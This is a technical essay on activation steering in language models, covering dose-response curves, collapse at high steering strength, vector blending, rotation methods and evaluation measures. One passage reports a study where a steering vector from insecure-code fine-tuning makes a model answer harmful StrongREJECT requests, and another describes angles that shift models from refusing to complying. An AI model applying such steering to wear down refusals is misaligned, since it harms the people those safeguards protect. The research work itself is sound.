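*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studied a path between two hidden states to find stable regions, where the output hardly changes, and the boundaries between them, where it changes quickly. It recorded the hidden states after the first layer for the last token of two prompts. It then ran one prompt 50 times, each time replacing its recorded state with one of 50 evenly spaced states between the two, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

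Behavior can change in unexpected ways as the steering multiplier increases. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an agentic model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the multiplier until the output suddenly broke down. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate multipliers made performance worse, while higher ones produced a new, stable pattern of behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, more steering only suppressed the model's usual tendency to ask the user, without producing a new behavior.

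Switching from a line to an arc would stretch some parts of such a curve, compress others, and change the norm at each point. The arc passes through the same directions as the line, so the switch would not avoid the bad section in the middle of the tool-use curve if the hidden state's direction causes it.

The geometry also makes it risky to summarize a curve by its slope. In the running example, the first 50 units of α raise the concept score by 0.42 and the fourth 50 raise it by 0.05, so the slope of a fitted line depends heavily on the range of α. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted dose-response curves to the behavior of steered models and rejected a proportional, linear response. It instead compares curves horizontally, measuring how much more steering one setting needs than another for the same effect. This comparison still works when the effect has reached its ceiling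 and a ratio of slopes therefore fails.

Comparisons between methods have a similar problem, because each method controls steering strength with a different parameter. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) put the rotating methods on a common scale by sweeping an angle from 0° to 180° and converting it to a target cosine where a method needed one. For addition, it swept the coefficient from −10 to 10. The angle that a given coefficient produces depends on each token's norm and starting score, so a point on the addition curve doesn't correspond to a single point on the other methods' curves.

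### Blending two steering vectors

The closest match to image interpolation is a blend of two steering vectors. Let a and b be steering vectors of length one with cosine ρ between them. The blend (1 − t)a + tb has norm

√(1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 − ρ))

which is lowest at the midpoint, where it equals √((1 + ρ)/2). This is the same dip as in the middle of a line between two noise vectors, but it has a different consequence. In an image generator, the blend is the state itself, and a short one gives a poor picture. In steering, the blend is what the engineer adds to the state, so a short one is simply a weaker intervention.

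*Creative Collision* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) blends steering vectors for the styles of two film directors, the optimistic Steven Spielberg and the darker Martin Scorsese. For each director, Sahoo and Shenk averaged the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model over 100 passages and subtracted the average over 100 neutral ones. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.29 at layer 28, so if both are scaled to norm 1, their midpoint has norm 0.80. They added blends of the two vectors at every layer from 20 to 38 while the model wrote short scenes about a moral choice, then measured the perplexity of the scenes under the unsteered model.

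At a strength of 2, the scenes had a perplexity of about 28 with the pure Spielberg vector and about 20 with the pure Scorsese vector, but only 8 to 9 with blends that were a quarter or half Scorsese. Sahoo and Shenk attribute the lower perplexity to the blends' smaller norm, since the half-and-half blend pushes the hidden state 20% less at the same nominal strength. They suggest that interpolating between opposed vectors could keep text coherent when strong steering is necessary.

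Weaker steering probably explains part of the result, but the experiment can't show how much. A fair test would give the blend and the pure vectors equal norms. At a strength of 2, the half-and-half blend adds a vector of norm 1.6, slightly more than a pure vector adds at 1.5. Yet Sahoo and Shenk report that the pure vectors already had the highest perplexity at 1.5, which suggests that direction matters too. They also find the blend equally similar to both directors at about 40% Scorsese. With two vectors of length one, this would happen at exactly 50%, so the vectors they used may have had unequal norms.

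Despite their low perplexity, the same blends produced run-on sentences averaging 280 to 305 tokens at strengths of 1.5 and above, which seems inconsistent with the stated limit of 200 tokens per scene. At 1.5, the moral-tone classifier scored every mixture near zero, so even the more coherent blends lacked the intended tone. At a strength of 1, the tone was darkest with a quarter Scorsese and about neutral with pure Scorsese. The scores varied widely between scenes, but they provide no evidence that behavior changes smoothly with the mix of vectors.

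The loss of norm depends on which traits one combines. *ORBIT* reports a cosine of −0.45 between its vectors for concise and expert writing, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. If all four vectors have length one, the average has norm 0.52 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second, so the same α adds a vector that is 63% longer for the second pair. In practice the vectors also differ in length, and the longer one can dominate the sum.

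One method in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) handles the unequal lengths by scaling each vector to length one, averaging them, and applying the average with one shared α. This makes it easy to add more traits, but the average gets shorter as traits accumulate. Its norm is 0.71 for two vectors at right angles and 0.45 for five, so unless one rescales the average or raises α, a model steered toward five traits gets less than half the total push of a model steered toward one.

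## More strength: from a stronger effect to collapse

Raising the steering strength α usually makes the intended behavior more common until, past some point, the text breaks down. That point depends on both the angle and norm of the steered state and how the model turns that state into next-token probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out exactly how these probabilities change with α in a very simple model, then how they change in a real transformer when α is very large.

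### A model simple enough to solve

The simple model keeps only the last step of a language model. It has one vector h for each context (the text to be continued) and multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. No layers come after the steering, and nothing normalizes h.

The training text is simple too. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has one probability after any context from its own concept and a lower one after any other context. If the concepts are lowercase and capital letters, for example, "e" is more probable after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". The model has learned all these probabilities perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that few abstract concepts match a fixed set of words, but these assumptions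 let them study α on its own.

The steering vector v is the usual difference of means. Adding αv to h changes the score of token z by α times a fixed amount M(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax:

M(z) = mean of log p(z) over contexts with the concept − mean of log p(z) over the contrast contexts

This quantity, the token's log-odds, is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. If p₀(z) is the probability without steering, the steered probability is

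p_α(z) = p₀(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. As an invented example, take a prompt after which "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.1%, "happy" 2% and "fine" 20%, with joy as the target concept:

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 2) | "fine" (M = 0) | All other tokens (M = −1) | Both joy words |
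|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 77.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 22.6% | 30.6% | 43.8% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 60.6% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 49.4% | 49.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, yet more steering eventually makes it less probable. The reason lies in the rate at which a token's probability changes:

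dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

Here M̄(α) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its log-odds are above this average and loses it once the average passes them. The average rises with α because steering keeps moving probability toward tokens with higher log-odds. It passes the log-odds of "fine" just before α = 1 and those of "happy" a little after α = 2. Tokens outside the concept always peak before tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds keep gaining probability however large α gets, and those with the lowest only lose it.

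The target concept as a whole behaves more simply. Let F be the total probability of its tokens. Then

dF/dα = F · (1 − F) · (mean M inside the concept − mean M outside it)

The factor F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1 and largest when F is one half, so F follows an S-curve as α increases. The curve is somewhat stretched compared with a standard logistic curve because the last factor also changes with α. At large α, the probability of any other concept approaches zero unless the concept contains a token with the highest log-odds. The paper's text describes some of these concepts as returning to their unsteered probability, but this contradicts its formula, which gives a limit of zero.

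The last result concerns the average prediction loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Near α = 0,

increase in loss ≈ ½ · α² · (average over contexts of the variance of M)

Averaged over all text, the increase in loss has no term proportional to the steering strength α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small α therefore roughly doubles the gain in the target concept but quadruples the damage, so weak steering does little damage relative to its effect. The loss can still fall on text about the concept itself, as it did for GPT-2 XL on sentences about weddings.

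At larger α, the loss in the simple model keeps rising roughly in proportion to α because nothing limits the scores. In a real transformer, normalization makes the loss level off.

### What remains at very large α

Suppose that steering adds αv at some layer of a transformer. The hidden state after the last layer is then

h_final = h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers add. Normalization keeps the input to each of those layers the same size however large α becomes, so the layer's output can never exceed some fixed size. A transformer has a limited number of layers, so R(α) stays below a fixed size too. Dividing by α gives

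h_final / α = v + (h + R(α)) / α

The last term shrinks to zero as α grows. Since RMSNorm discards length, the normalized final state approaches Norm(v), and the token scores approach

y = W · Norm(v)

The prompt no longer appears in this formula. The limit becomes a good approximation once αv is much larger than h + R(α). For example, if h + R(α) has norm 400 and αv has norm 4,000, the final state is within 6° of the steering vector.

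The loss plateaus because the model's predictions have stopped changing. This may also be why collapsed text repeats itself. If steering continues while the model writes, the model draws every token from the same distribution, whatever came before. That distribution can include several tokens, because normalization caps the scores in a real transformer. In the simple model, the scores grow without limit, so the token with the highest log-odds ends up with all the probability.

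At α = 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded the ten most probable next tokens. Steering toward depression gave words such as "sadness" and "despair", medicine gave "cardiovascular" and "neurological", and mathematics gave "algebra" and "Pythagorean". For sycophancy, the list included "you", "brilliant" and "impeccable". For lying, it included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", mostly words one might use to talk about lies. A model steered this strongly produces words related to a concept, which is different from showing the behavior.

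Rotating every token's state along an arc until it aligns with the steering vector would remove the prompt, as very strong addition does. But the states would keep their ordinary norm, so later layers would still contribute a good part of the final state, and the model would compute something from a pure concept vector. The formula thus separates two kinds of damage from very strong addition. The change in direction removes the prompt, and the extra norm makes the contribution of the remaining layers negligible.

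### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models toward twelve concepts by adding the vector at every token of the prompt. The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

To check the rise and fall of single tokens, they followed the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. In every model family, most of these rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. This evidence is limited, because tokens still in the top eight at such a high strength are a small and unusual part of the vocabulary. The winning tokens had the highest log-odds when steering was applied at the last layer, as in the simple model, but generally not when it was applied at intermediate layers. Steering at early layers often favored tokens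 unrelated to the concept.

The paper tested the S-curve by generating 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and asking Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. It describes the expected shape as "more often true than false". The curve was less clean for harder concepts such as lying than for joy, less consistent in Llama 2, and erratic when steering was applied at early layers. In some cases, a dash or a period became the most probable token over a range of strengths, so the concept became rarer as strength increased, then more common again.

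The judge also caused a false peak when Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil. The curve rose early, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" in the early texts as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of this peak. The original prompt was deliberately lenient and accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so these curves can plateau at a high level even when the output has completely collapsed.

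The prediction about loss was the best supported. In all the models, loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flattened at large α.

### Measured dose-response curves

An experiment on harmful behavior shows how quickly an effect can turn into collapse. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can also cause it. To build the vector, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, and averaged the differences between their hidden states.

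They then added the resulting vectors to the original model at each of its first 16 layers and gave it 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A judge model scored each answer for harmfulness and coherence. An answer counted as coherent if its coherence score was above 50 out of 100.

At α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was harmful. The number of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose to 27 at α = 2 and 117 at α = 2.5, then fell to 40 at α = 3 and none at α = 5. It fell because fewer answers were coherent, only 63 at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. The incoherent answers repeated formatting markers or were nearly empty.

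Cao and colleagues warn that a chart of the harmful answers alone would make the model look safe again at high strength. In their counts, fewer answers were coherent at α = 3 than at α = 1, but the vector had a much stronger effect on the coherent ones, with 63% of them harmful at α = 3 compared with 0.3% at α = 1.

These values of α apply only to this setup. With α at 3, 23% of answers were harmful and coherent in one run and 34% in another when four middle layers were steered, compared with 13% when the first 16 layers were steered. Vectors added at successive layers accumulate in the residual stream, and hidden states in early layers usually have small norms, so the same α can produce a much larger change relative to the hidden state's norm.

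Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found that the limits on steering strength differed between models. The steering vector was the difference between the mean hidden states for prompts that asked for an analogy and prompts that asked for a literal explanation. Xu tested it on requests for literal explanations of 300 new topics. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the quality of the analogy, fluency and how well it answered the question, and Xu took the harmonic mean of the three scores.

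Gemma 2 9B scored 3.22 without steering and 3.94 at α = 1. All three Gemma 2 models peaked at that strength and collapsed at 1.5 and above, where all three scores fell together. The three Qwen 2.5 models were still improving at α = 2, the highest strength tested. Asking for an analogy worked better than steering in every model and raised Gemma 2 9B's score to 4.54.

Xu suggests that the usable range is wider in Qwen 2.5 because its pretraining already included examples of following instructions, while Gemma 2 learned to follow instructions only later. A simpler explanation is that α = 1 may have been a larger relative push in Gemma than in Qwen, because Xu did not scale the vectors to the norm of the hidden states. Comparing the models at equal relative strength would show how much of the difference remains.

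### How one word can take over

Xu's first version of the analogy vector failed in a way that resembles the large-α limit. At α = 2, the word "imagine" appeared 37 to 40 times in Gemma's output, compared with 0 to 2 times without steering, and the combined score fell from 3.0 to 1.4. For a question about how two computers open a connection, the output at α = 1 used the analogy of knocking on a door before speaking, but at α = 2 it repeated "imagine" over and over. Llama 3.1 8B was much less affected. The word appeared 4 times in its output, and its score fell from 2.8 to 2.6.

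The cause was an overlap between the steering vector and the row of the output matrix W that gives "Imagine" its score. The vector's component along this row had about 10% of the vector's norm in Gemma and 8% in Llama, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions typically overlap by less than 2%. As α grows, the token scores approach W · Norm(v), so a token whose row overlaps with v more than the others do gets a higher score, and softmax magnifies the difference.

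Xu cleaned the vector by subtracting the part that lies along the row of each troublesome token t. With uₜ as that row scaled to length one,

v_clean = v − Σ (v · uₜ) uₜ

This shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. At α = 2, "imagine" now appeared 3 to 6 times in Gemma and once in Llama. At strengths between 0.5 and 1, where the original vector had caused no problems, both versions worked about equally well.

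At α = 3 and above, other words, such as "okay" and "picture", dominated the output. The reweighting formula gives a reason to expect this, because once the token with the highest log-odds is removed, the token with the next highest takes its place. Gemma's combined scores on the 300 test topics also came from the cleaned vector, and they fell as α rose from 1.5, so cleaning fixed one loop but did not prevent the decline.

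### What "more intense" can mean

More steering is often described as a more intense behavior, but this can refer to three different things:

- **Frequency** is how often the behavior appears across answers.
- **Extremity** is how far the behavior goes within one answer.
- **Concentration** is how narrowly the next-token probabilities rest on a few tokens.

These can change separately. In the invented example about joy, the two joy words together have a probability of 98.5% at α = 3 and nearly 100% at α = 5, so frequency has almost stopped rising. Meanwhile, "ecstatic" goes from about half of the probability to 88%. If a judge only checked for joy, its scores would barely change while the text became more repetitive.

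Common measurements often mix frequency and extremity. An average trait score of 50 out of 100 could mean that every answer shows the trait moderately, or that half show it fully and the rest not at all. StrongREJECT's scoring records whether the model refused and, separately, how convincing and specific the answer was. But Cao and colleagues counted any score above zero as harmful, so a vague answer counted as much as a detailed plan. Their curve therefore measures frequency, with a filter for coherence. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues covers frequency and concentration but not extremity, because in the simple model a token either belongs to a concept or does not.

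A transformer normalizes its final state before computing token scores, so any concentration of probability must come from the state's direction, not its norm. In the simple model, which lacks this step, the norm controls concentration. Doubling the norm of h doubles every score, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable.

The norm of the added vector αv affects frequency, extremity and concentration mainly by changing the hidden state's direction. If the hidden state is also longer after steering, later layers can change it less, which should push frequency and concentration closer to their limits. Dose-response curves can't confirm this effect of length because raising α changes the hidden state's angle and norm together.

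Xu's control shows that the size of an addition isn't enough to cause collapse. Random vectors with the same norm as the analogy vector left Gemma 2 9B's score at about 3.22 for every α from 0 to 2. A random vector is almost at right angles to the hidden state, so adding it both lengthens and turns the state, but it did no measurable harm at strengths where the analogy vector ruined the text. The cleaned vector is also evidence against size as the cause, because cleaning changed the norm by only a few percent but removed most of the repetition. At these strengths, collapse depends on which direction the state turns toward.

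### How to tell that text has collapsed

Researchers often check for damage from steering with standard benchmarks, which can miss it. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six personas, including an evil, a humorous and a defeatist one. For each persona and strength, they generated 200 answers in each of five runs, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for the trait and for coherence from 0 to 100. Coherence fell at much lower strengths and more steeply when steering amplified a persona than when it suppressed one.

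They compared these scores with three standard measures. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the one that makes up facts, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed.

Perplexity roughly tracked the loss of coherence in Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose mainly when steering amplified a persona. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence suffered far more in one of them.

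MMLU is probably insensitive because the answer is a single letter. The model does not write a long text in which errors could build up, and it can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. But when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every token of the prompt, MMLU scores fell as they increased α for the concept of evil. Izawa and colleagues, by contrast, added their vectors at the response tokens. A stable MMLU score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were steered and how strongly.

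Perplexity can also refer to two different tests. In one, the steered model predicts ordinary human-written text, as in the loss curves from the eleven models. In the other, the unsteered model predicts text that the steered model wrote. Izawa and colleagues used the second test, as did the experiment that blended the styles of two film directors. The second test measures how surprising the text is rather than how bad it is. A lively, unusual answer can be surprising, while a loop such as "imagine imagine imagine" becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions.

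A coherence judge comes closer to measuring what users would notice, but it has its own weaknesses. Its instructions define 0 as text that isn't even valid English, 50 as a rambling answer that makes some sense, and 100 as an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. A wrong or malicious answer can still score 100. But the instructions also require a perfect answer to contain no hallucinations, so a persona meant to invent facts can lose points for doing so. A drop in that persona's coherence score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its writing has broken down.

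To check the judge, Izawa and colleagues showed three people 60 pairs of texts and asked which text in each pair was more coherent. The three people agreed with the judge 92% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, at 80%, for the evil and defeatist personas.

The same scores suggest that collapse depends on where the vector enters the model. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream also amplifies information unrelated to the persona. In each model, they located the three attention heads (small units within one attention layer) that contribute most to all six personas, and steered only those. They then calculated the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, this score was 61 when they steered the three heads and 18 when they steered the residual stream at the end of the layer.

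Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying the evil, sycophantic and fact-inventing personas, where steering the residual stream immediately after the attention step worked better.

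## Steering by rotation

Rotation methods turn a hidden state toward or away from a steering vector and leave its norm unchanged. An early example is Householder Pseudo-Rotation, which Pham and Nguyen published in 2024. It builds on the Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector across a plane through the origin and so changes its direction but not its norm. According to You and colleagues, the method trains one component to detect undesirable hidden states and another to predict how far to turn each one.

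Newer methods skip this training and use the same difference of means as ordinary steering. Their papers report better control than addition, less damage to the text, or both, and mostly attribute these gains to the geometry. But these methods also differ from plain addition in which layers and tokens they change and how far they turn each token's state, which could account for much of the gain.

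### Turning within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate hidden states within one fixed plane. They compute a difference of means at every layer and use the one most similar, on average, to the others as the plane's first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the direction in which these difference vectors vary most across layers, after subtracting any overlap with b₁.

The method splits a hidden state h into the part h_P that lies in the plane and the part h_Q at right angles to it. It then replaces h_P with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

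h′ = h_Q + ‖h_P‖ · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

An angle of 0° points this part of the state along the steering vector, and 180° points it the opposite way. The same angle θ applies at every layer. The rotation happens right after each normalization step, so it changes the copy that the attention or feed-forward step reads and doesn't edit the residual stream directly.

An angle is more practical to set than the coefficient α used in addition. Hidden-state norms grow with depth, so addition needs a different α at each layer, and α has no upper limit. Vu and Nguyen also conclude from RMSNorm that the direction contains the information and that steering should change only the direction.

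Adding a steering vector moves the state along a line, and rotating the state moves it along an arc through the same directions. If a normalization step follows, addition therefore gives the next layer the same input as some rotation. Directional ablation removes the component along the steering vector, which leaves the state pointing in the same direction as a rotation to 90° from that vector. So Vu and Nguyen present both addition and ablation as special cases of rotation.

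In tests of refusal on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, addition and rotation, each tuned separately, scored within two percentage points of each other on every measure, as expected from this equivalence. Rotation's advantage here was that it was easier to tune, because it required setting one angle instead of a coefficient for every layer.

The angle works as a gradual control. As θ goes around the circle, the models shift from refusing to complying and back. Emotion changes in a similar way. Vu and Nguyen steered between happiness and sadness, and between anger and calm, while a second model rated the emotion in each answer. The happiness rating was low at 0°, rose steadily to a high level at 140° and dropped again between 290° and 310°. The anger rating stayed high up to 50°, fell between 60° and 120° and remained low until 180°. Answers to the question "How are you feeling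 today" went from numbness at 0°, through melancholy at 50° and contentment at 100°, to delight at 230°. Vu and Nguyen did not try addition on emotion, so these results don't show whether an angle gives finer control than α.

### How much of the state moves

Rotating within a fixed plane limits how far the hidden state can turn. Suppose a state has norm 100 and its component in the plane has norm 15. Pointing that component along the steering vector gives a concept score of 0.15, the highest this plane allows. Even a half turn within the plane turns the whole state by only 17°, because the component outside the plane, with norm 99, doesn't change.

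This limit may explain the method's mild side effects better than the fixed norm does. Vu and Nguyen compared rotation in their plane with rotation in the plane that contains the hidden state and the steering vector. Both rotations preserve the norm, but the second turns the whole state. They swept θ around the full circle in each plane and measured the perplexity of the generated text under the unsteered model.

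| Model | No steering | Fixed plane, mean | Fixed plane, highest | Plane through the state, mean | Plane through the state, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

Benchmark scores dropped at most rotation angles but returned to normal near 90°. Vu and Nguyen think this is because the plane through the state overlaps with unrelated features, but the geometry suggests a more specific explanation. In that plane, the remainder, which holds the information about the prompt, shrinks to nothing at 0° and 180° and reverses sign past either point. Near 90°, most states barely move because they are already almost at right angles to the steering vector.

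According to Vu and Nguyen, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle in the fixed plane, while two models with 3 billion often did not. For example, Qwen2.5-3B answered English prompts with refusal phrases in Chinese. An adaptive variant, which rotates only hidden states with a positive component along the steering vector, brought the small models' perplexity closer to normal.

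With the adaptive variant, scores on six short benchmarks of 100 questions each stayed near their unsteered level at all rotation angles. The main exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped between 160° and 280°. Text generation slowed by less than 4%.

### Target angles and fixed turns

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) attribute the failures on small models to a flaw in Angular Steering's formula. They argue that the formula does not always preserve the norm, and that the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. In their proof, they set θ to 0°, where they expect the formula to leave the hidden state unchanged, and show that it usually changes the state. They conclude that the norm changes too.

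That conclusion doesn't follow, because a vector can change direction without changing norm. For example, if the part in the plane has coordinates (3, 4), its norm is 5, and at 0° the formula replaces it with (5, 0), which has the same norm. In general, h_P and h_Q are at right angles, so the squared norm of the steered state is ‖h_Q‖² + ‖h_P‖² for every θ. This equals the squared norm of the original state, so Angular Steering does keep the norm.

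The two methods define θ differently. Angular Steering moves the part of the state in the plane to the angle θ, while Selective Steering turns it by θ from wherever it starts. With θ at 200°, states at 20° and 100° both end at 200° under Angular Steering, but at 220° and 300° under Selective Steering. Angular Steering therefore erases the differences in angle between tokens, which may be one reason it does more damage.

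Dang and Ngo tested both formulas on the same layers with the same θ. Their formula changed the models' behavior strongly, while Angular Steering's hardly changed it. But they had chosen θ to suit their own formula, and the same θ produces a different intervention in the other. A change in norm can't explain the difference in results, since both formulas preserve the norm.

Selective Steering also steers fewer layers, rotating only those where the mean hidden states of the two example sets have components of opposite sign along the steering vector. This excludes most early layers, where the two sets hardly differ. In three models, Dang and Ngo applied the same rotation to all layers, the early half, the late half, a random half or the selected layers. In every model, rotating the selected layers changed behavior the most. All five versions keep the norm, so this gain comes from the choice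 of layers.

The measure of repetition is the share of 4-grams (sequences of four consecutive words or tokens) that are repeats. For the rotation methods, the figures are averages over angles all around the circle.

| Model | Angular Steering | Adaptive variant | Selective Steering | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
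| Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 42% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 51% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 6% | 11% | 2% |

Selective Steering greatly reduced repetition in the Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1 8B. The figures for Gemma 2 9B conflict with Vu and Nguyen's report that larger models stayed coherent. They measured low, steady perplexity for this model, but that doesn't show its output was coherent, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so also has low perplexity.

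Directional ablation produced the least repetitive text in five of the eight models tested, even though removing a component shortens the hidden state. The comparison is uneven because ablation has only one setting and usually makes a small change. The result still shows that text can stay fluent when the norm is not exactly preserved.

Selective Steering also preserved general ability better than Angular Steering. On grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 88% with or without Selective Steering, compared with 85% for the adaptive variant of Angular Steering and 0% for the standard version. However, Dang and Ngo provide little evidence about addition. In their main test, the scores for addition match those for standard Angular Steering to four decimal places in every model, so the two sets may not come from separate experiments.

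### Turning each token toward the truth

You et al. rotate the whole hidden state instead of rotating within a fixed plane. Their steering vector is the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false answers. The method scales the current state to length one, uses spherical linear interpolation (slerp) to move it a fraction t of the way along the arc toward the steering vector, and multiplies the result by the original norm. At t = 1, the state would point in the direction of the steering vector, and only its norm would still depend on the prompt.

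To support keeping the norm fixed, they measured it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The mean norms for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer, so the norm carries almost no information about truthfulness. Steering toward truth therefore doesn't require changing the norm, though changing it could still be harmless.

A gate sets t separately for each token, using the concept score c of its hidden state. It computes

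δ = −tanh(κc)

which is close to −1 for a state that points along the steering vector and close to 1 for one that points the opposite way. The constant κ controls how quickly δ responds to c. If δ is no higher than a threshold β, the gate leaves the token alone. Otherwise,

t = t_max · (δ − β) / (1 − β)

where t_max is the largest fraction allowed. The following table shows the effect with κ = 20, a value the paper suggests, and with β = 0.3 and t_max = 0.8, which worked well in one of its tests. The last column gives the relative strength at which addition would produce the same direction.

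| Starting concept score | Fraction t | Turn | Final concept score | Equivalent relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0° | 0.00 | 0 |
| −0.02 | 0.09 | 8° | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| −0.05 | 0.53 | 49° | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| −0.10 | 0.76 | 73° | 0.92 | 2.43 |

A small difference in the starting score determines whether the gate leaves a token's activation unchanged or rotates it most of the way. Standard addition, which uses one α for all tokens, could not reproduce this.

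The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its three multiple-choice scores depend on how much probability the model gives to true answers compared with false ones. For free-form answers, one judge model rated truthfulness and another rated informativeness, and You and colleagues multiplied the two percentages to get a combined score.

| Model and method | Multiple-choice average | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
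|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, addition | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rotation | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, addition | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rotation | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

Rotation clearly scored highest in multiple choice. In Llama, it did not make free answers more truthful, and the combined score was higher only because the answers were more informative. The prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, so the rotated model probably gave that reply less often. Addition seems to have made that reply more common in Qwen, where nearly every answer was truthful but far fewer were informative.

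You et al. also tested Llama on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. Rotation beat addition by 11 points on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and by 10 on StoryCloze, which asks for the better ending to a story. It led by less than 1.5 points on the other three, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and filling in blanks.

### What the gate and the layers contribute

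Without the gate, rotation still outperformed addition on multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-7B. But the quality of free-form answers fell sharply once t_max exceeded 0.6, whereas with the gate it held up even at a t_max of 1. Both versions preserve the activation norm, so the gate must account for this difference.

Strong rotation can seriously degrade a model's answers even with a gate. You et al. steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no instruction tuning, using a gate that lets more tokens through. Raising t_max from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of truthful answers from 59% to 97% but cut the share of informative ones from 92% to 12%. The combined score fell from 54 to 11, compared with 36 for the unsteered model.

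For free answers, the number of layers steered mattered more than the choice between rotation and addition. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rotating at two layers instead of one raised the combined score from 52.2 to 73.9. This 21.7-point gain is more than four times rotation's lead over addition in the main test. Steering four or five layers gave a score of about 70.

You et al. also tried to measure the damage to the hidden states directly, using effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states spreads over from the singular values of a matrix with one state per row. It falls when steering makes the tokens more alike. They steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at ten strengths with each method, with the gate disabled. Where the effective rank had fallen by about 50, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with addition. On free answers,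 stronger addition had no effect or did harm, while rotation helped over a wide range.

This is their strongest evidence for the geometry, but the comparison probably still includes per-token calibration. They disabled the gate by moving β to the end of its range. (The paper gives the value as 0.999, which would leave almost every token alone, so they presumably meant −0.999.) With β near −1, the formula becomes

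t ≈ t_max · (1 + δ) / 2

which still depends on each token's concept score. With κ at 20, a token with a score of −0.1 gets a t more than fifty times as large as a token with a score of 0.1.

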